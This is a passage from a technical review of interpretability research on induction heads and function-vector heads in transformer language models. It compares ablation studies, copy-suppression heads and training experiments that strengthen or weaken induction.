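The order was reversed for token-loss difference, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on 10,000 texts, again with exclusion. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues had found clear effects in models with at most six layers, though they removed heads one at a time with the attention patterns frozen and did not spare any FV heads.

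*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the two comparisons in newer models and also measured how the harm varied with position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads harmed early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The harm from removing FV heads then stayed roughly level, while that from removing induction heads kept growing.

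This pattern explains how the two measures can disagree. If removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference does not change, even though the model predicts worse throughout. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.1, even though the loss rises less at both tokens than it does when FV heads are removed.

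Something similar happened in the paper's baseline, a standard 3-billion-parameter model. Removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, but removing FV heads did more harm even to late predictions. A larger effect on token-loss difference therefore doesn't show that a model relies more on induction heads to predict late tokens.

During training, few-shot performance improved in all the paper's 3-billion-parameter models while the token-loss difference shrank. The difference shrank because the models' predictions of early tokens improved more than their predictions of late ones.

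### What exclusion leaves untested

The results with exclusion are good evidence that a high induction score is a poor guide to a head's importance for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in the larger models, removing most of the highest-scoring induction heads hurt average performance across the 19 tasks no more than removing random heads did.

Ablations that spare heads with high function-vector (FV) scores are weaker evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need induction. Suppose 20 heads have high induction scores and three of them also have high FV scores. Removing all 20 lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, but removing the other 17 and the next three on the list lowers it by only 2. Yin and Steinhardt would attribute the difference to the information that the three spared heads carry about the task. But sparing those heads also preserves the induction they perform.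 They might perform the induction that matters most, or they might be able to compensate for the loss of the other 17.

A more direct test would replace the output of each of these three heads with its own average over prompts for the same task. The average keeps what the head contributes to the function vector and removes whatever it copied from the current prompt. If accuracy did not drop, the model's performance on that task would not depend on the head's induction behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation used an average over their task dataset, which is not designed to separate the two contributions.

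Excluding the top 2 percent of heads by induction score also keeps FV heads that rank just below the cutoff, so ablating the FV set may still remove some induction. The loss is probably modest if those heads have low absolute induction scores.

The comparison is also uneven, because the FV score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks and the induction score only measures attention on random tokens. Even if the two mechanisms were equally important, we would expect the FV score to better identify heads that matter for other few-shot tasks. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggests that this difference in scoring is not the whole explanation. The paper selected token-level induction heads by their causal effects too, yet removing these heads did little harm to tasks such as translation in Llama-2-7B. Removing FV heads significantly damaged tasks that required more than word-for-word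 copying.

FV heads may not be a uniform group either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for task-sensitive heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wang selected heads mainly by how much their direct effect on the answer depended on the example labels, and did not use the FV score. Some of these heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed it. Removing a whole group of heads can therefore have little effect even when parts of the group have large effects in opposite directions.

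Wang's tasks were hard for these models. Pythia-410M chose the right one of two labels only 54.6 percent of the time before ablation, and 61.4 percent without the suppressing heads. Even so, one group of heads suppressed the right answer on a number rule but supported it on antonyms. The FV score is an average over tasks, so a head with a high score may reduce performance on some of them.

### Reconciling the two studies

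Apart from the exclusion of FV heads, the two ablation studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| Heads removed | Top 1% and 3% by prefix matching | Top 1% to 20% by either score |
| FV heads spared | No | Yes, in the experiments with exclusion |
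| Tasks | Invented patterns and language classification, with two to four labels | 19 varied tasks, many based on words or facts known from training |
| Average used in ablation | General English text | Few-shot tasks |

In both studies, removing the top induction heads does more harm than removing random ones when FV heads are not excluded from the ablation, but the two studies give different explanations for this.

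We would expect Crosbie and Shutova's attention knockout, which seems to favour induction, to lower performance even if the effect came from some of the heads also being FV heads. The attention patterns in GPT-J suggest that FV heads read earlier labels through the same links that the knockout blocks, so it would have disabled them too.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that has already learned which currency each country uses only has to detect that the prompt calls for a currency, and a function vector can supply that information. With labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", the model has more to learn from the examples, which may be why removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B harmed its classification of film reviews far more with these labels than with meaningful ones.

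An average over many tasks could hide an effect like this. If removing induction heads lowered scores by 20 points on four of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged, the average would fall by only about 4 points.

A model may also need other heads to find the answer once it has identified the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B with the abstract pattern A B A. Without examples, the model completed the pattern correctly 1 percent of the time. Adding a function vector raised accuracy to 86 percent, but only to 13 percent when nine heads that retrieve the answer from the prompt were also removed. The result shows that strong information about the task is not always enough. These retrieval heads are not necessarily induction heads, but induction heads could also fetch an earlier label.

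Model size is a less likely explanation. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less in larger models, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models bigger than any Yin and Steinhardt tested. The models come from different families, though, so training or architecture may matter more than size. The choice of average probably matters little, since zero and mean ablation gave almost the same result on the Repetition task in Llama-3-8B.

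Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments in Llama-3-8B while sparing the top FV heads would help decide between the main explanations. If removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, the overlap with FV heads would explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. If accuracy still fell sharply, the choice of tasks would be the better explanation.

### Heads that change role during training

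Yin and Steinhardt also computed both scores at eight points during the training of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores kept rising until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before FV heads were strong, so something else must have supported the early gains. Induction heads are an obvious candidate. Ablating them partway through training would test this, but the published ablations used the finished models.

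Many of the strongest FV heads started with induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, and the heads that finished as induction heads had low FV scores throughout. Some concept-level heads seem to have a similar history. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that several of them in OLMo-2-7B were good at copying single tokens before they began to copy whole words, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

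Yin and Steinhardt suggest two possible explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Models learn induction first because it is simpler, and some heads later switch to the function-vector mechanism because it works better on few-shot tasks. This would explain why induction heads appear first and why the change goes only one way, but not why some FV heads never had high induction scores.

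The second explanation is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention has become more varied, even if the head can still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still did a lot of harm. But it is more plausible than they suggest, because they counted any head outside the top 2 percent as having a low induction score, and many FV heads are not far below that cut-off.

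A head's score on random tokens would fall whether the head had lost the ability to perform induction or had started to use it more selectively, so a falling score can't distinguish between the two. Blocking the induction links of these heads at successive points in training would show whether few-shot accuracy came to depend less on those links.

### Depth-grown and looped models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* is the closest replication and applies Yin and Steinhardt's method to three kinds of model. The largest version of the baseline has 36 separately trained layers and 3 billion parameters. The depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it also has 36. Each copy then trains independently. The looped model has 28 distinct layers but runs eight of them twice, so each token still passes through 36.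 All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

The contrast that Yin and Steinhardt found between few-shot performance and token-loss difference also appeared in all three models, so it is not specific to the models they chose.

When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance and token-loss difference both fell further in the depth-grown and looped models than in the baseline. In these two models, induction heads also became more important than FV heads for predicting tokens late in a text. The relative importance of the two kinds of head evidently depends on a model's design as well as its size.

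The few-shot test may understate the role of induction heads, because the researchers replaced the heads' outputs only from the last token of the prompt onwards, so the heads could still process the examples normally. That processing could matter, since Crosbie and Shutova's attention patterns show Llama's top induction head already matching words by category within the prompt.

Duplicating layers also duplicates induction heads. The researchers traced the depth-grown model's 12 strongest induction heads back to four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of these four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from those two. In the looped model, strong induction heads appeared on both passes through the repeated layers.

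The depth-grown model might rely more on its induction heads because they are stronger, since its top heads finished training with higher scores than the baseline's. This would not explain the looped model, whose top heads scored about the same as the baseline's but had a larger effect when removed. The researchers trained only one model of each design at each size, so some of the differences could be chance variation between training runs.

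## High-scoring heads that do not copy and low-scoring heads that matter

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends on repeated random tokens. A head can attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it, or affect the model's answer mainly by changing what later heads do. Other heads score close to zero but supply information that induction heads need. Researchers have documented individual heads of each kind, using measurements that show what the score leaves out.

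### Heads that suppress the token they find

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. They called these heads "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the results they could not explain. A ranking by prefix matching alone will include these heads, although they don't meet the copying requirement in the definition of an induction head.

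A negative copying score does not prove that a head suppresses anything. The scale starts at −1, and a head that promoted all 25 tokens in the test sequence equally would score about −0.9. To show suppression, researchers need to measure the head's signed effect on the attended token's logit, without the ReLU.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (10.7). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

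The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of them, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78 percent of the time.

Head 10.7 also differs from an induction head in its query, which depends on the token the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head's query encodes the current token. When McDougall and colleagues built a query from each possible prediction and compared it with the keys for all tokens, that token's own key got the highest attention score 95.7 percent of the time.

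This explains how such a head could get a high prefix-matching score without matching any prefix itself. On repeated random tokens, the induction heads in the middle layers have already promoted the right next token before layer 10. Head 10.7 should then attend to the earlier copy of that token, which is the position that the score counts as correct. Ablating the earlier induction heads would test this, because head 10.7 should then stop attending to that position.

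McDougall and colleagues also compared heads in several models on repeated random tokens and on the sentences about Mary and John. Head 10.7 ranked first for lowering the correct token on the random sequences and for copy suppression on the sentences. They found the same behaviour in GPT-2 medium and a weaker form of it in Pythia models.

### Why the sign of an ablation effect matters

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already come across head 10.7 in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 heads that is mainly responsible for this prediction, and tested it by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. In this test, the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 2.62. Removing head 10.7 raised the lead to 3.27, and also removing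 a similar head, 11.10, raised it to 4.07.

A researcher who recorded only the size of these changes would see that both heads matter for the task, but not that they push the model away from the right answer.

Head 10.7 is useful on ordinary text. Mean-ablating it raised the average loss, though by at most about 0.015 nats, and most of this effect came through the head's direct contribution to the logits. McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression may help by reducing overconfidence, since removing the direct contribution made the slightly overconfident model slightly underconfident. They leave open whether this is why such heads form.

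To find out how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token. They then calculated

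$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where each $D$ measures how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model, first with the restricted head and then with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by its average. The result was 76.9 percent. On the texts where removing the head made the most difference, it was 88.1 percent.

This is strong evidence that suppression is the head's main function, but the restricted version still uses the head's own attention weights. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

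Such heads can distort the result of a group ablation. Suppose a researcher removes ten heads with high prefix-matching scores. If nine each add 1 to the correct token's logit and the tenth subtracts 3, removing all ten lowers the logit by 6, although the nine copying heads contributed 9. Measuring each head's signed effect on that logit before grouping the heads would reveal the partial cancellation.

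Suppressing heads outside the removed group can also hide the effect of an ablation. If a researcher removes heads that promote a token, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so they suppress less and offset some of the loss. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small, suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads. The same could happen with induction heads.

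### A translation head with a low copying score

The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in layer 7 of their 40-layer model has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of 0.20. A head in layer 21 that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. The translation head is better at finding the right token but promotes it less selectively.

The translation head's copying score of 0.20 means that between 43 and 60 percent of its positive effect on the tokens in the sequence went to the token it attended to, depending on how one reads the formula. The share was between 90 and 95 percent for the literal copying head, and would have been 4 percent for a head that promoted all 25 tokens equally. Despite its low score, the translation head clearly copies random tokens, but it also promotes others.

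On translated sentences, the head attends to the word in the other language that should come next, but it does not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. When the model is translating "largest" into French, for example, the head could pass on the word's meaning, and a later layer could convert that meaning into "grand".

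The copying score would miss this contribution because it covers only the direct path to the logits. Olsson and colleagues still found that the head's direct effects, summed over the whole passage, favoured the right translation, so the head probably contributes both directly and indirectly.

Ablating one path at a time could separate what the head adds directly to the logits from what it contributes through later layers. If removing only the contribution through later layers harmed translation more than removing only the direct one, that would support the explanation that later layers process the head's output. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on this model, so the explanation remains a guess.

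### Induction heads that mark a position

Wang and colleagues used this kind of test in GPT-2 small and found induction heads whose main contribution to the task is not copying. Their method, path patching, measures how one head affects a chosen later part of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and save those outputs too.
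3. Run the original sentence again, but give one head its output from the second sentence and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. Record what the chosen later part would now receive.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what that later part receives, and measure the change in the lead of "Mary" over "John".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found that the name movers copy "Mary" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer their attention away from "John". They call these S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence). The S-inhibition heads rely on information that several earlier heads, including induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, write at the second "John".

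At the second "John", the two induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as the induction rule requires. But the sentence does not continue with "went" this time, so copying it would not help. Their output instead indicates that "John" has appeared before and where. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where the name movers use it.

To test what information matters, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token. When the replacements came from sentences that were misleading about the position of the first "John", the lead fell at least 88 percent as much as when they made the equivalent change to the S-inhibition heads. When the replacements came from sentences with a different name in the same position, the fall was less than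 8 percent as large. The heads therefore mainly contribute information about position, which a copying score does not measure. The test changed both kinds of head at once, so it does not show how much the induction heads contribute by themselves.

Removing heads from the circuit shows that the task depends on the induction heads. The table includes two weaker induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, and two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

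| Heads removed from the circuit | Lead of "Mary" in logits |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 | 0.97 |
| The same heads, except 5.5 | 2.12 |
| The same heads, except 6.9 | 1.46 |
| Previous-token head 2.2 | 2.28 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Both previous-token heads | 1.31 |

(In their main test, the intact circuit's lead works out to about 3.1 rather than 2.62, and the full model's is 3.56.) All the heads outside the circuit were already missing, so removing the same heads from the full model might do less damage.

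The usual scores correctly identify heads 5.5 and 6.9 as performing induction on repeated random tokens. On that input, both are among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that contribute most to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating them on the sentences about Mary and John would confirm that they matter there too, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model solves that task by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

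### Previous-token heads in pretrained models

A perfect previous-token head has a prefix-matching score of zero because it puts all its attention one position back, while the correct target in the second copy of a 50-token block is 49 positions back. The standard induction mechanism still can't work without the information this head writes about each preceding token. Like context-matching heads and the early-layer heads that Huang ablated, previous-token heads can affect copying without scoring as induction heads.

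Wang and colleagues found heads 2.2 and 4.11 by testing which heads affect the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". On random tokens, these two attend to the previous token more than any other heads in GPT-2 small. Removing head 4.11 from the circuit cut the lead by a third, and removing both cut it by half.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, by contrast, removing head 4.11 from the full model hardly affected copying. The tasks differ, and the circuit has only these two previous-token heads, so removing one leaves fewer heads to compensate than in the full model.

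In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found the same difference between removing one previous-token head and removing many. Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A returns at the end, so the model should predict B. The first model, which had 124 million parameters and was built like GPT-2 small, was right 16.1 percent of the time. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point.

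In three larger models, Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads at once, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This is what we would expect if induction heads rely on several of them. But the intact models were hardly ever right in the first place:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.05% | 81 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.00% | 20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4.80% | 96 |

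The models gave so few correct answers before the ablation that accuracy could fall to zero even if the ablation only slightly weakened their tendency to predict B. In OLMoE-1B-7B, removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy. Measuring the log-probability of B, or testing with a whole repeated block, would give a clearer result.

A large effect from ablating previous-token heads would not show that they matter because of induction, since other parts of the model may use the same information. Comparing an ordinary ablation with a pattern-preserving one would show how much of the damage comes from changes in where later heads attend. Path patching into the keys of the induction heads, as Wang and colleagues did, is a more specific test.

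### Symbolic induction heads

Yang and colleagues used the patterns A B A and A B B to identify heads in Llama-3-70B that follow a rule similar to induction but do not depend on matching tokens. They propose that the model solves these patterns in three stages. Heads in early layers record which items in each example are the same. Heads in the middle layers, which they call symbolic induction heads, use the earlier examples to predict whether the next item should be an A or a B. Heads in later layers then retrieve the token that A or B stands for in the current example.

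To find the symbolic induction heads, they used pairs of prompts like these:

- cup dog cup, tree salt tree, pen hat
- dog cup cup, salt tree tree, hat pen

Both prompts should continue with "pen". In the first prompt, the third item repeats the first item, and in the second prompt, it repeats the second item. Yang and colleagues took a head's output at the end of the second prompt and inserted it at the end of the first prompt. If the head carries the rule "repeat the second item", the answer should shift from "pen" to "hat". If it only carries the token "pen", the answer should stay "pen".

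Their score measures how far the insertion shifts the answer:

$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{hat}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{pen}}) - (\ell_{\text{hat}} - \ell_{\text{pen}})$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit on the first prompt, and the star marks its value after the insertion. If the logit for "pen" is higher than the logit for "hat" by 5 before the insertion and by 2 afterwards, the head's score is −2 − (−5) = 3.

The causal score has a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix matching, partly because of the design. A head that only copies a token should have a causal score near zero, because the right token is the same in both prompts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head form separate sets, but a few heads could still do both, even with a weak correlation across thousands of heads.

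The attention patterns suggest why the two kinds of head are easy to confuse. From the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend mainly to the last item of each completed example. Each of these items follows a separator, and the prompt also ends with a separator, so a head that matched literal tokens would attend to the same items. But it would also attend to the middle items, which follow separators too, whereas the symbolic heads pick out items by their place in the pattern.

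Yang and colleagues also calculated a function-vector score for each head on the same patterns. This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the symbolic induction score, so the symbolic induction heads and the function-vector heads appear to be largely the same for this task.

When Yang and colleagues removed the heads for either of the other two stages, again starting with the highest causal scores, the probability of the right answer fell to zero as quickly as it had for the symbolic induction heads. They chose the heads on one set of 20 prompts and tested the ablations on another 20, so the heads' apparent importance was not just luck on the first set.

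The control removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. This accounts for differences between layers, but it is less strict because it compares the most important heads with those least likely to matter. Removing random heads from the same layers would probably have done more damage than the control did, though probably less than removing the selected heads.

A task without literal repetition can reveal heads that a test on repeated random tokens misses, but the prompts need careful design. If the two prompts had different correct tokens, a head that only copied the answer could also have shifted the model's prediction, and the score would not have distinguished it from a head that carried the rule.

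## Models trained to have stronger or weaker induction heads

Ablations test a model after training, but researchers can also change the training so that induction heads become stronger or weaker, then check whether in-context learning and dependence on the heads change too. In the clearest of these experiments, a model with fewer and weaker induction heads still learned many tasks from examples, often better than an ordinary model.

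### Adding copying exercises to the training data

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on four kinds of data. The baseline data contained only natural text. The other three kinds also contained snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same order ("induction"), in reverse ("anti-induction") or in an order chosen at random each time ("balanced"). At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

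The researchers scored each head on two copies of 500 random tokens. Their "copy score", like the prefix-matching score, measures only attention. At 0.13 billion parameters, two heads scored above 0.5 in the baseline model, three in the induction model, four in the balanced model and one in the anti-induction model. In the two smaller sizes, the highest scores were close to 1, and snippets made strong heads appear two or three layers earlier.

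The 1-billion-parameter models' highest scores, however, were well below 0.5. The baseline had the earliest peaks, and they were higher than the other models' early peaks. The snippets therefore did not strengthen induction heads at every size, although the paper's abstract says they reliably did.

Sabry and Belz then zeroed the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list. The changes in the table are percentages of the intact model's accuracy, so a change of −19.5 percent lowers accuracy from 20.0 to 16.1. The last column shows the change minus the effect of removing random heads.

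| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | Without top induction heads | Without random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B: baseline | 5.3 | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B: induction | 4.1 | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
| 0.13B: anti-induction | 3.8 | −5.3% | +5.3% | −10.6 |
| 0.13B: balanced | 5.2 | −19.2% | 0.0% | −19.2 |
| 0.5B: baseline | 9.6 | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B: induction | 7.8 | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
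| 0.5B: anti-induction | 8.4 | −8.3% | −1.2% | −7.1 |
| 0.5B: balanced | 10.4 | −12.5% | 0.0% | −12.5 |
| 1B: baseline | 20.0 | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B: induction | 15.2 | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |
| 1B: anti-induction | 14.7 | −12.9% | +0.7% | −13.6 |
| 1B: balanced | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% | −4.7 |

At every model size, the baseline lost the largest share of its accuracy without its top induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained only on natural text depend most on these heads, and that higher scores do not imply greater dependence. They suggest that the early snippets led several heads to learn the same function, so the model could work without some of them.

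The evidence for this is weakest in the smaller models, where the snippets did raise the scores. Removing the top heads from these models lowered their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the smallest baseline, removing random heads raised accuracy from 5.3 to 6.2 percent, so changes of about this size can occur for reasons unrelated to induction. The smallest models also did just as well when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which suggests that they were not learning the tasks from the prompt. At 0.5 billion parameters, the induction model had the largest drop in accuracy after subtracting the effect of removing random heads.

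The drops are larger in the 1-billion-parameter models, but at that size the baseline had both the stronger early heads and the greater dependence, so the comparison does not distinguish the score from dependence.

The way they chose heads could also explain part of the result. They describe the ablated group as the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, but because each layer has at most 24 heads and they remove at least one, they remove exactly one head from every layer. That is between 4 and 8 percent of all heads, and it includes heads from layers with no induction heads. Of the 30 heads removed from the 1-billion-parameter baseline, 12 showed some induction, compared with six of the 30 removed from the induction model. The baseline may have lost more accuracy because it lost more induction heads. Removing progressively more heads from each model would help to distinguish this explanation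 from redundancy.

The snippets did not improve few-shot learning either. The largest baseline scored about 5 points higher than the other three models. Nearly three quarters of its lead over the induction model came from four tasks: writing a word in capitals, capitalising its first letter, picking the first of three items, and picking the first of five. The baseline also predicted ordinary text better at every size, as we would expect if the snippets replaced useful training data. The four largest models all scored between 23.6 and 24.3 percent on 14 standard benchmarks, but many of their results were close to chance, so these tests were unlikely to reveal a difference.

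### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tried to weaken induction heads instead. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if the same token followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", it leaves out the second "cat" and the second "sat" because "The cat" and "cat sat" have appeared before. These tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not directly trained to predict them.

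The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, from the same starting weights on about 42 billion tokens. HAPAX left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. A stricter version left out 52.5 percent because it also treated similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space in front, as repeats.

This rule removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. If "sat" follows "cat" again, the prediction does not count, but if "ran" follows "cat" for the first time, it does. So for the tokens that count, copying what followed an earlier occurrence is always wrong. This probably explains why the HAPAX model became worse at repeating natural text as training continued.

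The researchers tested copying by giving the models a block of 25 random tokens, followed by the same block without its last token. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at predicting the missing token was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89 percent lower.

The HAPAX model also had fewer heads with high prefix-matching scores. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The ten highest-scoring heads averaged 0.61 in the ordinary model, 0.40 with HAPAX and 0.36 with the stricter version.

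These averages overstate how much induction remained. The researchers mean-ablated the heads one at a time and found that six of the HAPAX model's top ten lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of the ordinary model's top ten. Many of the remaining heads still attended to the right token but no longer promoted it.

The attention pattern may persist because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test whether previous-token heads encourage prefix matching, Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer containing them from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the score of a strong induction head, but the heads whose scores rose most were also among the ordinary model's top five at the end of training.

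### Tasks that need no literal copying

HAPAX considerably worsened performance on few-shot tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. For example, accuracy at choosing the first of three words fell from 94.9 to 19.1 percent. Results were mixed on tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt. Sahin and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 22 of these tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22. The table shows results for some of the tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

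| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Writing a word in capitals | 79.1% | 62.2% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Sentiment, with the right label absent from the examples | 2.8% | 35.4% |

The sentiment results probably reflect repetition more than learning from examples. Each label follows the same punctuation, so HAPAX discourages the model from giving a label that has already appeared in the prompt. This hurts when the examples include the right label and helps when they don't. When Sahin and colleagues removed the right answer from the examples in every task, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of 28 tasks, but its tendency to avoid repeating labels must account for some of that lead.

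The first three tasks are better evidence. Their answers usually differ from one question to the next, and removing examples with the right answer hardly changed either model's accuracy. The HAPAX model learned these tasks well with much weaker induction. It may have done better than the ordinary model because the loss is averaged over only the tokens included in it. With 31.7 percent of tokens left out, each remaining token has about 46 percent more weight, so the model gets more training on text that it can't predict by copying.

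The stricter version did better than the ordinary model on only seven of 24 tasks with significant differences, though it did better on nearly all the translation tasks. It copied less than the first HAPAX model but also trained on fewer than half of the tokens, so it is hard to tell which change hurt its performance.

Few-shot accuracy on tasks with new answers developed at about the same time in the HAPAX and ordinary models, although the HAPAX model had no phase change. The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, so models do not seem to need many strong induction heads before they can form function-vector heads.

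Token-loss difference, by contrast, rose suddenly in the ordinary model but became negative in the HAPAX model and kept falling. When Sahin and colleagues measured it only at positions that induction could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the ordinary model's sudden improvement on this measure therefore came from predicting repeated text.

### Lowering the score without stopping the copying

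Before they settled on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress prefix matching directly. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} s_h$$

Here $s_h$ is the prefix-matching score of head $h$, $N$ is the number of heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When they computed the scores on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but still used it on natural text. When they computed the scores on the training text, the scores fell on both kinds of input, but the model could still copy random tokens.

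The model attended one position past the usual target. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it would attend to "on" instead of "sat". It could still copy "sat" from there, presumably because a previous-token head had stored information about "sat" at that position. The prefix-matching score does not count attention to "on", so a low score did not mean that the model had stopped copying. This separates score from behaviour more strongly than the snippet experiments do, but it arose because the training penalised the score itself.

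The researchers also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, the resets led to about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as in ordinary training. Copying still helped the model predict the training text, so it kept forming new induction heads.

### Following one head's score and its ablation effect

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed how quickly induction heads form by changing how often a model learns from certain texts. To choose the texts, they estimated each one's influence on a head:

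$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta} f$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on text $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the right token on repeated random sequences. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each change in the weights. A positive result means giving the text more weight in training should strengthen the head's copying.

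Researchers ranked about a million of Pythia-14M's training texts and selected the top 100,000, many of which contained repetitive code or markup. Repeating these texts during training made an induction head's prefix-matching score rise sooner, and ignoring them delayed the rise. Repeating or ignoring random texts had little effect. All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the changes mainly affected when the heads formed.

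Chen and colleagues also checked whether the score tracked the effect of ablation. They gave the model random sequences in which A B C appears once and A B returns after a gap, so the next token should be C. They then zeroed the head and measured how far the logit of C fell:

$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{intact}}(C) - \ell_{\text{without } h}(C)$$

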